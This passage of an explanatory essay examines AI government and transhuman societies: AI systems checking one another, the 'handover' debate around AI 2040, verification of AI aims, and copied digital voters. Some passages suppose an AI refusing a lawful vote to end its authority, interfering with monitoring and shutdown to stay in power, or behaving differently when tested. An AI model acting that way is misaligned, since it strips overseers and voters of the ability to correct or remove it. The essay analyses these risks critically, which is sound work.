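A country could instead divide power among several AI systems. One might run the ministries, another audit them and a third rule on complaints. Parliament could set each system's aims separately, or different owners could each control one. The auditing system might find that the allowance in seaside towns was far below advertised rents and block the next payments until the ministry's system corrected them.

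The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal for how the world should manage the arrival of superintelligence, relies on this kind of checking through the 2030s. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the proposal, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything an AI did and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. This is closer to Madison's system than a ministry buying its own auditor, because a Chinese company's AI that monitored an American one would report to people who wanted to catch the American AI misbehaving.

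The arrangement loses most of its value if the systems are copies of one model. Suppose a ministry, an auditor and a court each miss 10% of unlawful orders. If their errors are independent, one unlawful order in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three use the same model, the auditor might miss 80% of what the ministry missed, and the court 90% of what both missed. Then 72 in 1,000 would get through, even though each institution would still miss only 10% when tested on its own.

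Copies of a model fail together for several reasons. They learned from the same data, so a document that misleads one will probably mislead the others. An update can introduce the same fault in all of them at once. Anyone who secretly alters the model before its release affects every branch of government that uses it. If a court and a ministry use the same model, the court may even find the ministry's reasoning unusually persuasive, because its own system would have reasoned the same way.

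Buying AI models from different developers helps reduce shared errors, but perhaps less than governments would hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

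Human institutions fail together too, as ministers, parliament and the courts did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. But a few people dissented and eventually changed the outcome. If copies of one model filled all three roles, there might be no such dissent. A government that used AI in every branch would have good reason to keep people in at least one, even if they made more mistakes than the AI on ordinary cases.

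### One AI with final authority

In an October 2026 post, *Against Against Handover*, Alexander defended handing control to AI. As Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI*, Alexander distinguished handover from "successionism", the view that AI should replace people as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best.

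Alexander described five versions of handover, which he called "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The names suggest very different amounts of power. Kemalist officers in Turkey saw themselves as guardians of a secular constitution and forced out four elected governments between 1960 and 1997, but they usually left everyday politics to civilians. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. "Parliament of Angels" recalls Madison's remark that if men were angels, no government would be necessary.

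The "God" version delegates the most to AI. Teslo thinks Alexander favours it, and quotes him as saying that he would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction as well as its own, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Its developers would set its aims at the start, and after that only the AI could change them. If it underpaid the seaside tenants by mistake, it would probably find the error sooner than any ministry would. But if it underpaid them because it had concluded that seaside towns should shrink, they could only try to persuade it otherwise.

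Some supporters of handover want the AI's aims to change as it reflects. Bentham's Bulldog's *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a Forethought post, proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on philosophy, once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. Values that shift with reflection would avoid making today's moral mistakes permanent. They would also make testing before the handover less informative, because people would be testing the AI's initial values and not the ones it would eventually act on.

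### The handover in AI 2040

*AI 2040* describes a narrower form of final authority and a much longer process for reaching it. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They move AI chips into data centres that both sides can inspect, and *AI 2040* estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In the mid-2030s both countries stop at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. They then spend several years using billions of these AIs, kept in secure data centres, to study alignment.

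People can still reverse course during this period. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction", in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapses, each country can quickly seize the other's computers or force the other to destroy them, so neither government has to trust the other's promises.

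Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. People keep the "policy layer", so an American president or Chinese leader still makes everyday decisions. But if someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse to launch them. Under this division, an elected government would still set the seaside tenants' allowance and could correct the mistake itself.

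The plan does not settle who would write the aims. Alexander expects people to spend years debating whether the AIs should follow government orders, follow the general will of humanity or search for moral truth themselves. He thinks the most likely result is that each country gives its AIs its own values, or leaves the choice to companies and individuals, and that the AIs then resolve conflicts by bargaining in ways people could not follow.

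People would give AIs final authority mainly because people are unreliable. A treaty might break down, a hidden project might overtake the inspected ones, or a leader might start a nuclear war. Aligned AIs with final authority could prevent all of this. But a system that can stop a president from misusing nuclear weapons can also stop a legislature from taking back control of them. If Congress lawfully voted to end the arrangement and the AI complied, Congress would still be sovereign and the AI would be a safeguard. If the AI refused because it thought the vote unwise, it would be ruling people. Alexander says people would keep the policy layer because the AIs were aligned. People's power would then depend on the AIs' continued goodwill, as a slave's freedom to act depends on having a kind master.

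The boundary between the layers would also be hard to maintain. Housing allowances clearly belong to policy and nuclear missiles to sovereignty, but the AI would need electricity to guard the missiles. It could reasonably treat a vote to close a power station, or to cut the budget for data centres, as a matter of sovereignty. The more the economy depended on AI, the more decisions the AI could claim on these grounds.

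Even people who know the plan well are uncertain how much control humans would keep. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors wrote that by the epilogue, which covers the period after the handover, "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs". The same author accepted that making AIs competent enough at philosophy for this might be very hard, and wished the team had thought about the problem more carefully.

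### How the two sets of controls compare

These designs replace some or all of the restraints on human government with technical safeguards. The table pairs each restraint with its closest technical equivalent.

| Human government | AI administration | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Elections: voters keep or remove those in office | Written aims: people state in advance what a system should pursue | Voters can reject a result that nobody had thought to forbid |
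| Courts: judges rule on cases that injured people bring | Testing: engineers try a system on cases they invent | Tests can come before any harm, but real cases include details nobody imagined |
| Press: reporters publish what officials want to hide | Monitoring: people or other AIs watch what a system does | Monitors can watch every action, but reporters can investigate the monitors too |
| Rival branches: each resists the others to protect its own power | Training: developers shape what a system tends to do | Rivalry works on officials with bad motives, while training tries to prevent bad motives |
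| Resignation: officials leave instead of carrying out an order | Shutdown: an authorised person turns a system off | One official can resign alone, but a shutdown needs access and a replacement |

Most restraints on human governments work after someone takes power. Voters choose candidates on limited evidence and correct their mistakes later. Courts, reporters and rival politicians also respond to what officials do. Acting afterwards can be soon enough because a bad minister still needs thousands of other people to cooperate and usually cannot do irreparable harm in the first week.

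Technical safeguards work mostly before a system takes power. Developers write its aims, train it and test it while they still control the computers, and they can decline to release it if they find a fault. Monitoring and shutdown are meant to continue afterwards, but they become weaker as a society relies on the system. Monitors may depend on it for the figures they check, and shutting it down to stop a fault could also stop pensions and hospital supplies. A system that wanted to stay in power would also have the most reason to interfere with monitoring and shutdown once it had the means.

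There are exceptions on both sides. Senators question judges before confirming them, and engineers can retrain an AI that has been in use for years. Still, the difference in timing matters because no test catches every fault. Suppose a government installs 20 successive versions of an AI, each with a 10% chance of a serious fault, and testing catches 95% of those faults. The chance that at least one faulty version is put into use is about 9.5%. If courts, voters and reporters could then correct nine out of ten of those faults in time, the chance of a lasting failure would fall to about 1%.

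AI ministers under a parliament would be subject to both sets of controls, at least while parliament had people able to use them. An AI with final authority would be subject only to the technical controls, and mainly before it took power. A cautious government could give a system power over one county for two years before extending it to the whole country. Engineers could then test the system on real decisions while voters elsewhere could still refuse it.

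### Whether anyone can verify an AI's aims

An irreversible handover requires far more confidence in alignment than a trial in one county does. The best recent evidence about how much confidence is possible is an October 2026 review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

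This is only partly reassuring for someone considering an AI government, because a system capable of governing a country would no longer be safe for that reason. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a parliament that read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view.

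The review assessed one company in 2026, so it does not show that verification will still be this poor in 2040. In the *AI 2040* scenario, AIs contribute tens of billions of researcher-years to the problem. Alexander acknowledges that people would be relying on AIs they did not yet trust to find out how to trust AIs. He answers that these AIs would be contained in secure data centres while people checked their work, and that the AIs might produce a new kind of AI whose alignment people could prove mathematically. If such a proof covered the right aims, it would be much stronger evidence than any test.

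Without a proof that a system is safe, tests can establish little about rare disasters. If the system makes no serious errors in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that it would make a catastrophic choice less than once in a million decisions, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble the real decisions. Testers could easily run three million benefit claims, but nobody has three million realistic coup scenarios. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way when it knows it is being tested, which recent models do not always do.

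Someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough for a handover. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers handovers by governments, coalitions of governments and humanity as a whole. A company could in principle make one too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to learn much more about how far AI companies have automated their own work. Without that information, a company might give its AIs authority over their own development before any parliament knew there was a decision to make.

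### Who writes the aims

AI companies currently write the documents that set out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's "Model Spec". Both documents rank instructions by their source. OpenAI puts its own most basic rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, then those from users. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight. Where those responsible for the model disagree about safety, Anthropic's official processes decide. The company justifies this rule by its responsibility for the model under current law, and does not claim any special wisdom.

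This ranking is sensible for a commercial product but would be strange for a minister. A country that appointed such a system would place its own laws below a foreign company's rules. This would usually make no difference, since both would require the system to pay the correct allowance. But in a dispute over an issue such as surveillance or emergency powers, a refusal based on the company's rules might protect citizens from their government or override the government they had elected.

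The published documents at least let people read and criticise a model's intended aims, which they often can't do with a politician's real ones. But publishing a document doesn't ensure that the trained model follows it. The documents also may not cover every model. Anthropic says that its constitution applies to its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. If a ministry bought one of those, the public would need to see that system's aims.

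AI companies have experimented with public input on the rules for their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. The participants' rules had about a 50 percent overlap with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. A model trained on the participants' rules performed about as well on language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias on a standard test. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people from several countries, compared their views with its Model Spec, and adopted some but not all of the resulting changes.

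These experiments show that ordinary people can write usable rules for a model. But the process was much more like consultation than legislation, because the companies chose the participants, interpreted their answers and decided what to adopt. For an AI minister, parliament could instead enact the aims as a statute, perhaps after a citizens' assembly had drafted them, and require the developer to show how it had trained the system to follow them. Voters could then blame legislators for bad aims. They would still need to trust engineers to translate a phrase such as "treat tenants fairly" into training, and the engineers might make many of the important choices in doing so.

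### The handover dispute of autumn 2026

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, described a "silent consensus" in favour of handover. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported that Ball called it "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" but added that not everyone who held it thought it was good. Ball writes on the team's blog in a personal capacity.

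Nobody has measured this consensus properly. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies supports some form of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the companies. She based this on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike has rejected Ball's description.

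Citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, Mills reported in Axios on 25 November that there was a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay, he had suggested that one possible future economy might have AI systems distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people. Mills also reported Amodei's view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not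 to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the report the same day, but Axios stood by its story. According to Castro, Amodei wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it were more efficient. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let AI do tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

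The distinction between governing and doing tasks is sound, and it answers most of the remarks Axios quoted. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without governing anyone. But some of the examples fall between the two. Choosing which people an economy should reward is a collective decision, much like writing a tax law, even if the AI derives its criteria from human values. Whether it amounts to handover depends on whether the public could change those criteria. Amodei's insistence on democratic processes suggests that it should be able to.

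Observers disagree about whether to believe Dario Amodei's denial that he supports AI handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz checked Amodei's public statements and found them consistent with the denial. The closest he found to a contradiction was a 2023 company slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval.

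Two of Amodei's rivals also spoke publicly against letting AI govern, in stronger language. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei accused unnamed executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The companies compete with one another, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, so each had commercial reasons to look like the defender of human control.

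Other critics object to handover itself. Teslo struggles to see what democracy would mean in a society whose direction people no longer choose, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. Zhou (2026) objects to Alexander's "God" version in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*.

Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the opponents. He argues that every alternative to handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. The instability comes largely from competition, as in the argument about gradual disempowerment. He says most AI companies know that the public does not want a handover, but have no better plan and hope that something democratic will emerge.

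As an alternative, the computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed using AI to monitor and control other AIs, and keeping aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones that the misaligned ones could never endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises the attempt but points out that it requires a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know how to set or enforce one. Barak thinks people will lose control on the present path.

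Mowshowitz's criticism is convincing against anyone who wants both to build superintelligence as fast as possible and to keep people in charge of it, but weaker against people who would accept a long delay. *AI 2040* assumes that rival governments can inspect each other's data centres for a decade. If so, they could use the same institutions to put off a handover. *AI 2040* argues in reply that treaties do not last, citing the START agreements on nuclear weapons, which lasted about thirty years. But governments can try to negotiate another treaty after one fails, whereas they might get only one attempt at a permanent handover.

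How long to wait depends on how quickly alignment research is improving. Suppose an agreement has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and half of all collapses lead to catastrophe. Each year of waiting adds about a 1% risk of catastrophe. If handing power to a misaligned AI would be equally catastrophic, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research reduces the chance of doing so by more than one percentage point. This calculation counts only catastrophes, so anyone who also values self-government for its own sake should be willing to wait longer.

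## A society of enhanced, long-lived or copied people

People might use technology to change themselves instead of handing power to AI. A transhuman society is one whose members have greatly extended their minds, bodies or lifespans this way. Nobody has yet made a healthy adult vastly more intelligent, doubled the human lifespan or copied a human mind, so claims about such a society are conjecture, based mostly on analogies.

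The rulers of such a society would still be persons with interests. An enhanced minister could want to keep the job, fear prison and deserve blame, so elections and rival institutions could influence the minister through motives that an AI system might lack. But democracy also relies on people being roughly alike. No politician today can think a thousand times faster than the voters, hold office for 200 years or be copied a million times.

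### Rulers whom ordinary voters cannot judge

Voters can remove a minister who is cleverer than they are, because they can judge results. Judging results becomes harder if the minister can explain away any bad one. For example, an enhanced housing minister might argue that more evictions now will prevent far more in fifteen years. The argument may be correct, but ordinary voters and journalists would have no way to tell. An enhanced opposition could expose a false argument, though it might keep quiet where all enhanced people share an interest, such as how much tax they pay.

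Greater differences in intelligence would also strengthen the case for rule by the knowledgeable, which Jason Brennan already makes about today's voters. The philosopher Daniel Wikler, quoted in the blog post *Future Incompetence*, notes that competence depends on surroundings. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on certain farms but not in a city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. The state then restricts that person's rights to protect them. Wikler concludes that an enhanced majority could justifiably do the same to people of normal intelligence. For example, if ordinary adults needed a month to understand a typical loan agreement, a humane government might appoint guardians to manage their money.

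The majority in this example created the danger, so it arguably has a duty to keep some loan agreements simple. Needing help with money also doesn't mean that someone should lose the vote. In 2019 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a rule that denied the vote to people under guardianship for all their affairs. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* also argues against Wikler, on classical liberal grounds. These are good moral replies, but ordinary people would need enough power to make an enhanced majority listen to them.

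### Fukuyama and Hughes on equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thought that equality might be the first thing transhumanism destroyed. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People have equal rights because they share a human essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence.
2. Transhumanists want to modify that essence.
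3. So enhanced people might claim greater rights, and others would have lost the usual grounds for refusing.

Fukuyama pointed out that women and black Americans had to fight for the equality that the Declaration of Independence promised to "all men". He expected the threat to be worse for people in poor countries, who would probably not get the technology. He weakens his argument by not defining the essence, so it is hard to say which enhancements would change it. A woman with a perfect memory, for example, could still suffer, love her children and resent an unfair law.

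The sociologist James Hughes bases rights on being an intelligent person, whether human or not, so on his view enhancement would not give anyone a claim to more rights than others. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) proposed that public health insurance should pay for enhancements and that regulators should check their safety. He expected technology eventually to guarantee everyone enough intelligence to be an active citizen. He feared almost the opposite of what Fukuyama did, that enhanced people, at first greatly outnumbered by ordinary people, would need a strong democratic state to protect them from persecution.

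In an interview published by IEET, a transhumanist think tank, Hughes said that citizenship should expand from "adult humans" to "competent persons". He wanted to include enhanced animals and sentient machines, but a test of competence can also exclude people. If Wikler is right that competence depends on surroundings, the standard could rise until ordinary adults failed it. Fukuyama's criterion of being human carries less of this risk for them. Hughes could avoid the problem by permanently fixing the standard at a level that nearly all of today's adults meet.

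Equal access would be difficult to achieve. *Life Extension and Civic Virtue* (Blake, 2025) notes that richer patients already have better access to new diabetes drugs. Suppose a better enhancement appears every five years and the public health service provides each one ten years after rich people first buy it. Everyone would eventually get every enhancement, but poorer people would always be two versions behind. Free access would also not help people who refused enhancement, perhaps for religious reasons.

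Some philosophers have proposed enhancing people's morals as well. Sparrow objects in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that the state would have to take sides on what morality requires. He adds that political equality would be harder to defend if anyone could reliably identify some people as biologically more moral than others.

### Agar on people who might count for more

The philosopher Nicholas Agar considers a deeper inequality, in which enhanced people would matter more, morally, than everyone else. Allen Buchanan, another philosopher, doubts that this is possible. He thinks that anyone who can reason about what to do and hold others accountable has the full moral status of a person, and that doing these things better adds nothing. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, compares moral status to the levels at a language school. Students in the intermediate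 class vary in ability, but one who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. His argument has four main steps:

1. Rocks, animals and persons have three different levels of moral status, so a much greater capacity for reasoning would probably bring a fourth.
2. People may sacrifice animals for important benefits such as medical research, so these "post-persons" might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people.
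3. Ordinary people would probably not receive enough in return.
4. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so it would be wrong to risk doing so.

Agar supposes that post-persons would treat ordinary people exactly as morality allows, and he thinks the result could still be terrible.

In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) finds a flaw in the third step. Agar infers how post-persons would treat us from how people treat monkeys. But people often treat monkeys wrongly, and Agar's post-persons never act wrongly. If morality required people to compensate animals properly, the comparison would predict a better outcome for us. Douglas also argues that post-persons' lives might be good enough to outweigh the harm to others, and that the people who became post-persons would benefit.

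The first step is also weak, because three levels of moral status are little evidence for a fourth. Agar thinks that ordinary people couldn't understand what gave post-persons their higher status and should defer to them about it, as students defer to better mathematicians. But unlike mathematicians, post-persons would gain from being believed, because they would acquire a right to sacrifice the people who believed them. Enhanced people might also sincerely but wrongly believe that they had a higher status. Blake cites evidence that rich people tend to attribute poverty to the failings of the poor, or even to something like biology. Enhanced people's belief in their own higher status could be politically dangerous whether or not Agar is right about moral status.

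### Rulers and judges who do not grow old

Death limits how long any ruler can stay in power, whatever the constitution says. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had stopped ageing. The researcher Anders Sandberg, a guest on the podcast, disagreed. He used data on past leaders to estimate that stopping ageing would keep authoritarian rulers in power only about four years longer on average, because rivals remove most of them before old age would.

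A dictator's death also changes less than one might expect. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). But a regime that survives can still change. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners.

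The average also hides the most dangerous cases. A researcher interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) said that after 20 years in power, dictators who rule personally leave office mainly by dying. Longer lives would therefore most help rulers who had already defeated their rivals. A dictator who doesn't age and has a 5% chance of losing power each year has about a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If better surveillance reduced the yearly risk to 1%, that chance would rise to 37%.

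In democracies, longer life would matter most for people whom voters cannot remove. Suppose a court has nine judges who each serve for 25 years. A seat opens about every three years, so a president who serves eight years appoints about three judges. If the judges lived 80 years longer and stayed until they died, a seat would open about every 12 years, and some presidents would appoint none.

Term limits are the obvious remedy. With 18-year terms, the same court would have a vacancy every two years however long its judges lived. Sandberg suggested limits for ordinary jobs too, perhaps a century in the same post. But rulers can abolish the limits on their own power. Between 1875 and 2015, presidents with authoritarian ambitions who abolished these limits increased their time in office by more than 40%. Term limits also leave former officials with their wealth and connections, and someone who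 stepped down at 60 could have another century to use them.

Longer-lived voters would also keep their votes for longer, so new generations would make up a smaller share of the electorate. In a stable population where everyone lived to 80, people who had turned 18 in the past 20 years would make up about a third of adults, compared with a seventh if everyone lived to 160. The sociologist Steve Fuller, quoted in *The irrationality of human confidence that an ageless existence would be better*, thinks that major breaks in thought have often needed new generations. But older voters can change their minds, and those who expected to live another century would have more reason to care about the distant effects of a policy.

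Blake is more worried about a society in which only the rich live to 160. Rich and poor people now pass through similar stages of life and can recognise themselves in one another. Turning 50 would mean something very different to someone with 110 years left than to someone with 30. Blake fears that the rich would then find it harder to see the poor as fellow citizens whose interests matter, though he doesn't think this settles whether to develop the treatments.

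### One voter who becomes 16.8 million

Copying a person would mean running a human mind as software, which nobody knows how to do. Philosophers disagree about whether the software would be conscious. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that an accurate enough copy would be. AI systems are already easy to copy, so copying would raise the same problem for elections if they ever gained the right to vote.

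Suppose a country has ten million ordinary voters and one person who exists as software. Every month, that person and all existing copies each make a copy, and every copy gets a vote.

| Months | Copies, including the original | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Almost none |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9.5% |
| 23 | 8,388,608 | 45.6% |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 62.7% |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 77.0% |

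After a year, the copies would barely affect an election. After two years they would be a majority, and a month later they would have enough votes to amend most constitutions. They would not have to persuade anyone, because they would start with the same memories and opinions. If running each copy cost $1,000 a year, 16.8 million of them would cost about $17 billion a year, so the richest people could in effect buy a majority.

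Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that ordinary democratic principles would give digital minds that can be copied quickly control of the state, including its power over taxes and property. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse two claims, that each digital mind could count for more than a person and that digital minds could outnumber people. The distinction matters in ethics, but digital minds that greatly outnumbered people could win elections even if each counted for no more than a person.

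Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. After 24 months, each copy in the example would have about one 17-millionth of a vote. Sharing a vote would prevent the takeover but become unfair as the copies' lives diverged. A copy who had spent thirty years in a different city, with her own job and family, would still have almost no say in the laws she lived under. Giving each copy a full vote after 18 years, as we do with children, would only delay the takeover. Officials would also have to decide whether a copy with a few altered memories was still a copy.

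The alternative is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, and argue that governments would soon restrict this, perhaps by making parents pay a deposit towards each child's needs. They think similar limits on digital minds could be acceptable if we would accept them for ourselves. Enforcement would be intrusive, because someone could make copies in secret on a private computer. In the forum discussion *Ideas wanted*, one commenter argued that anyone rich enough to run copies would probably want them, and that copies without votes could become a huge majority.

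Copying would also weaken the threat of punishment, and being able to punish rulers is one of the main advantages of having people in that role. Bostrom and Shulman point out that prison may not deter copies who would gladly sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. They suggest penalising the group or whoever created it. Penalising the group could deter such copies, but it would also punish members who had done nothing wrong.

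Shulman and Bostrom hope for a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, which could still make humans far richer than they are now. Humans would need a way to enforce the deal after losing their majority. One proposal is to create a majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether designing minds to consent to the deal would be objectionable. It would be objectionable at least on democratic grounds, because the government would be choosing its voters' opinions before they could vote.

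### Merging with AI to keep control of it

Some technologists think that people could keep control of advanced AI by joining it. Elon Musk co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016 partly for this reason. The argument has three steps:

1. People will lose control of AI if it becomes far more capable than they are.
2. Connecting their brains to AI would make people more capable as AI improved.
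3. So people who merged with AI could stay in control.

Neuralink's first patient, a paralysed man who received an implant in 2024, used it to move a cursor and play chess. This helped him greatly, but it is far from matching an advanced AI system. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that faster connections between brains and computers would help healthy people less than one might expect, because our eyes already take in information quickly and the limit is how fast the brain can make sense of it.

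If the AI half did nearly all the thinking, the human half might have little control. A merged minister whose implant proposed 10,000 decisions a day would have too many to review properly, like the benefits official with 400 claims. Competition could also make the human half a burden. For some years after computers overtook the best human chess players, teams of humans and computers could still beat computers alone, but the human partner added less as the programs improved.

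Merging would not remove the need for alignment either, and it would give a misaligned system direct access to someone's brain. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced neurotechnology to allow fairly precise control of human motives. They warn that governments could use it to instil loyalty, and that people might change themselves in ways that removed any wish to change back. Accountability would also suffer if a minister experienced an implant's suggestions as their own ideas. The minister would not know whether they or the implant had produced a decision, so a parliamentary committee could not find out.

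Even a successful merger might not keep today's people in control. *Weak transhumanism* describes Agar's argument that radical enhancement could change people's values so much that they would find their earlier lives boring and irrelevant. In that case, the person who agreed to merge would have given power to someone with different aims. People who did not merge would have no more control than before, unless they could hold the merged people to account.

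Running human minds as software might work better. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than brains. If so, digital officials could supervise AI systems at a speed closer to the systems' own. But ordinary voters would have to supervise those officials. At 1,000 times normal speed, an official would experience 5,000 years between elections held five years apart, and waiting a week for parliament to answer a question would feel like 19 years.
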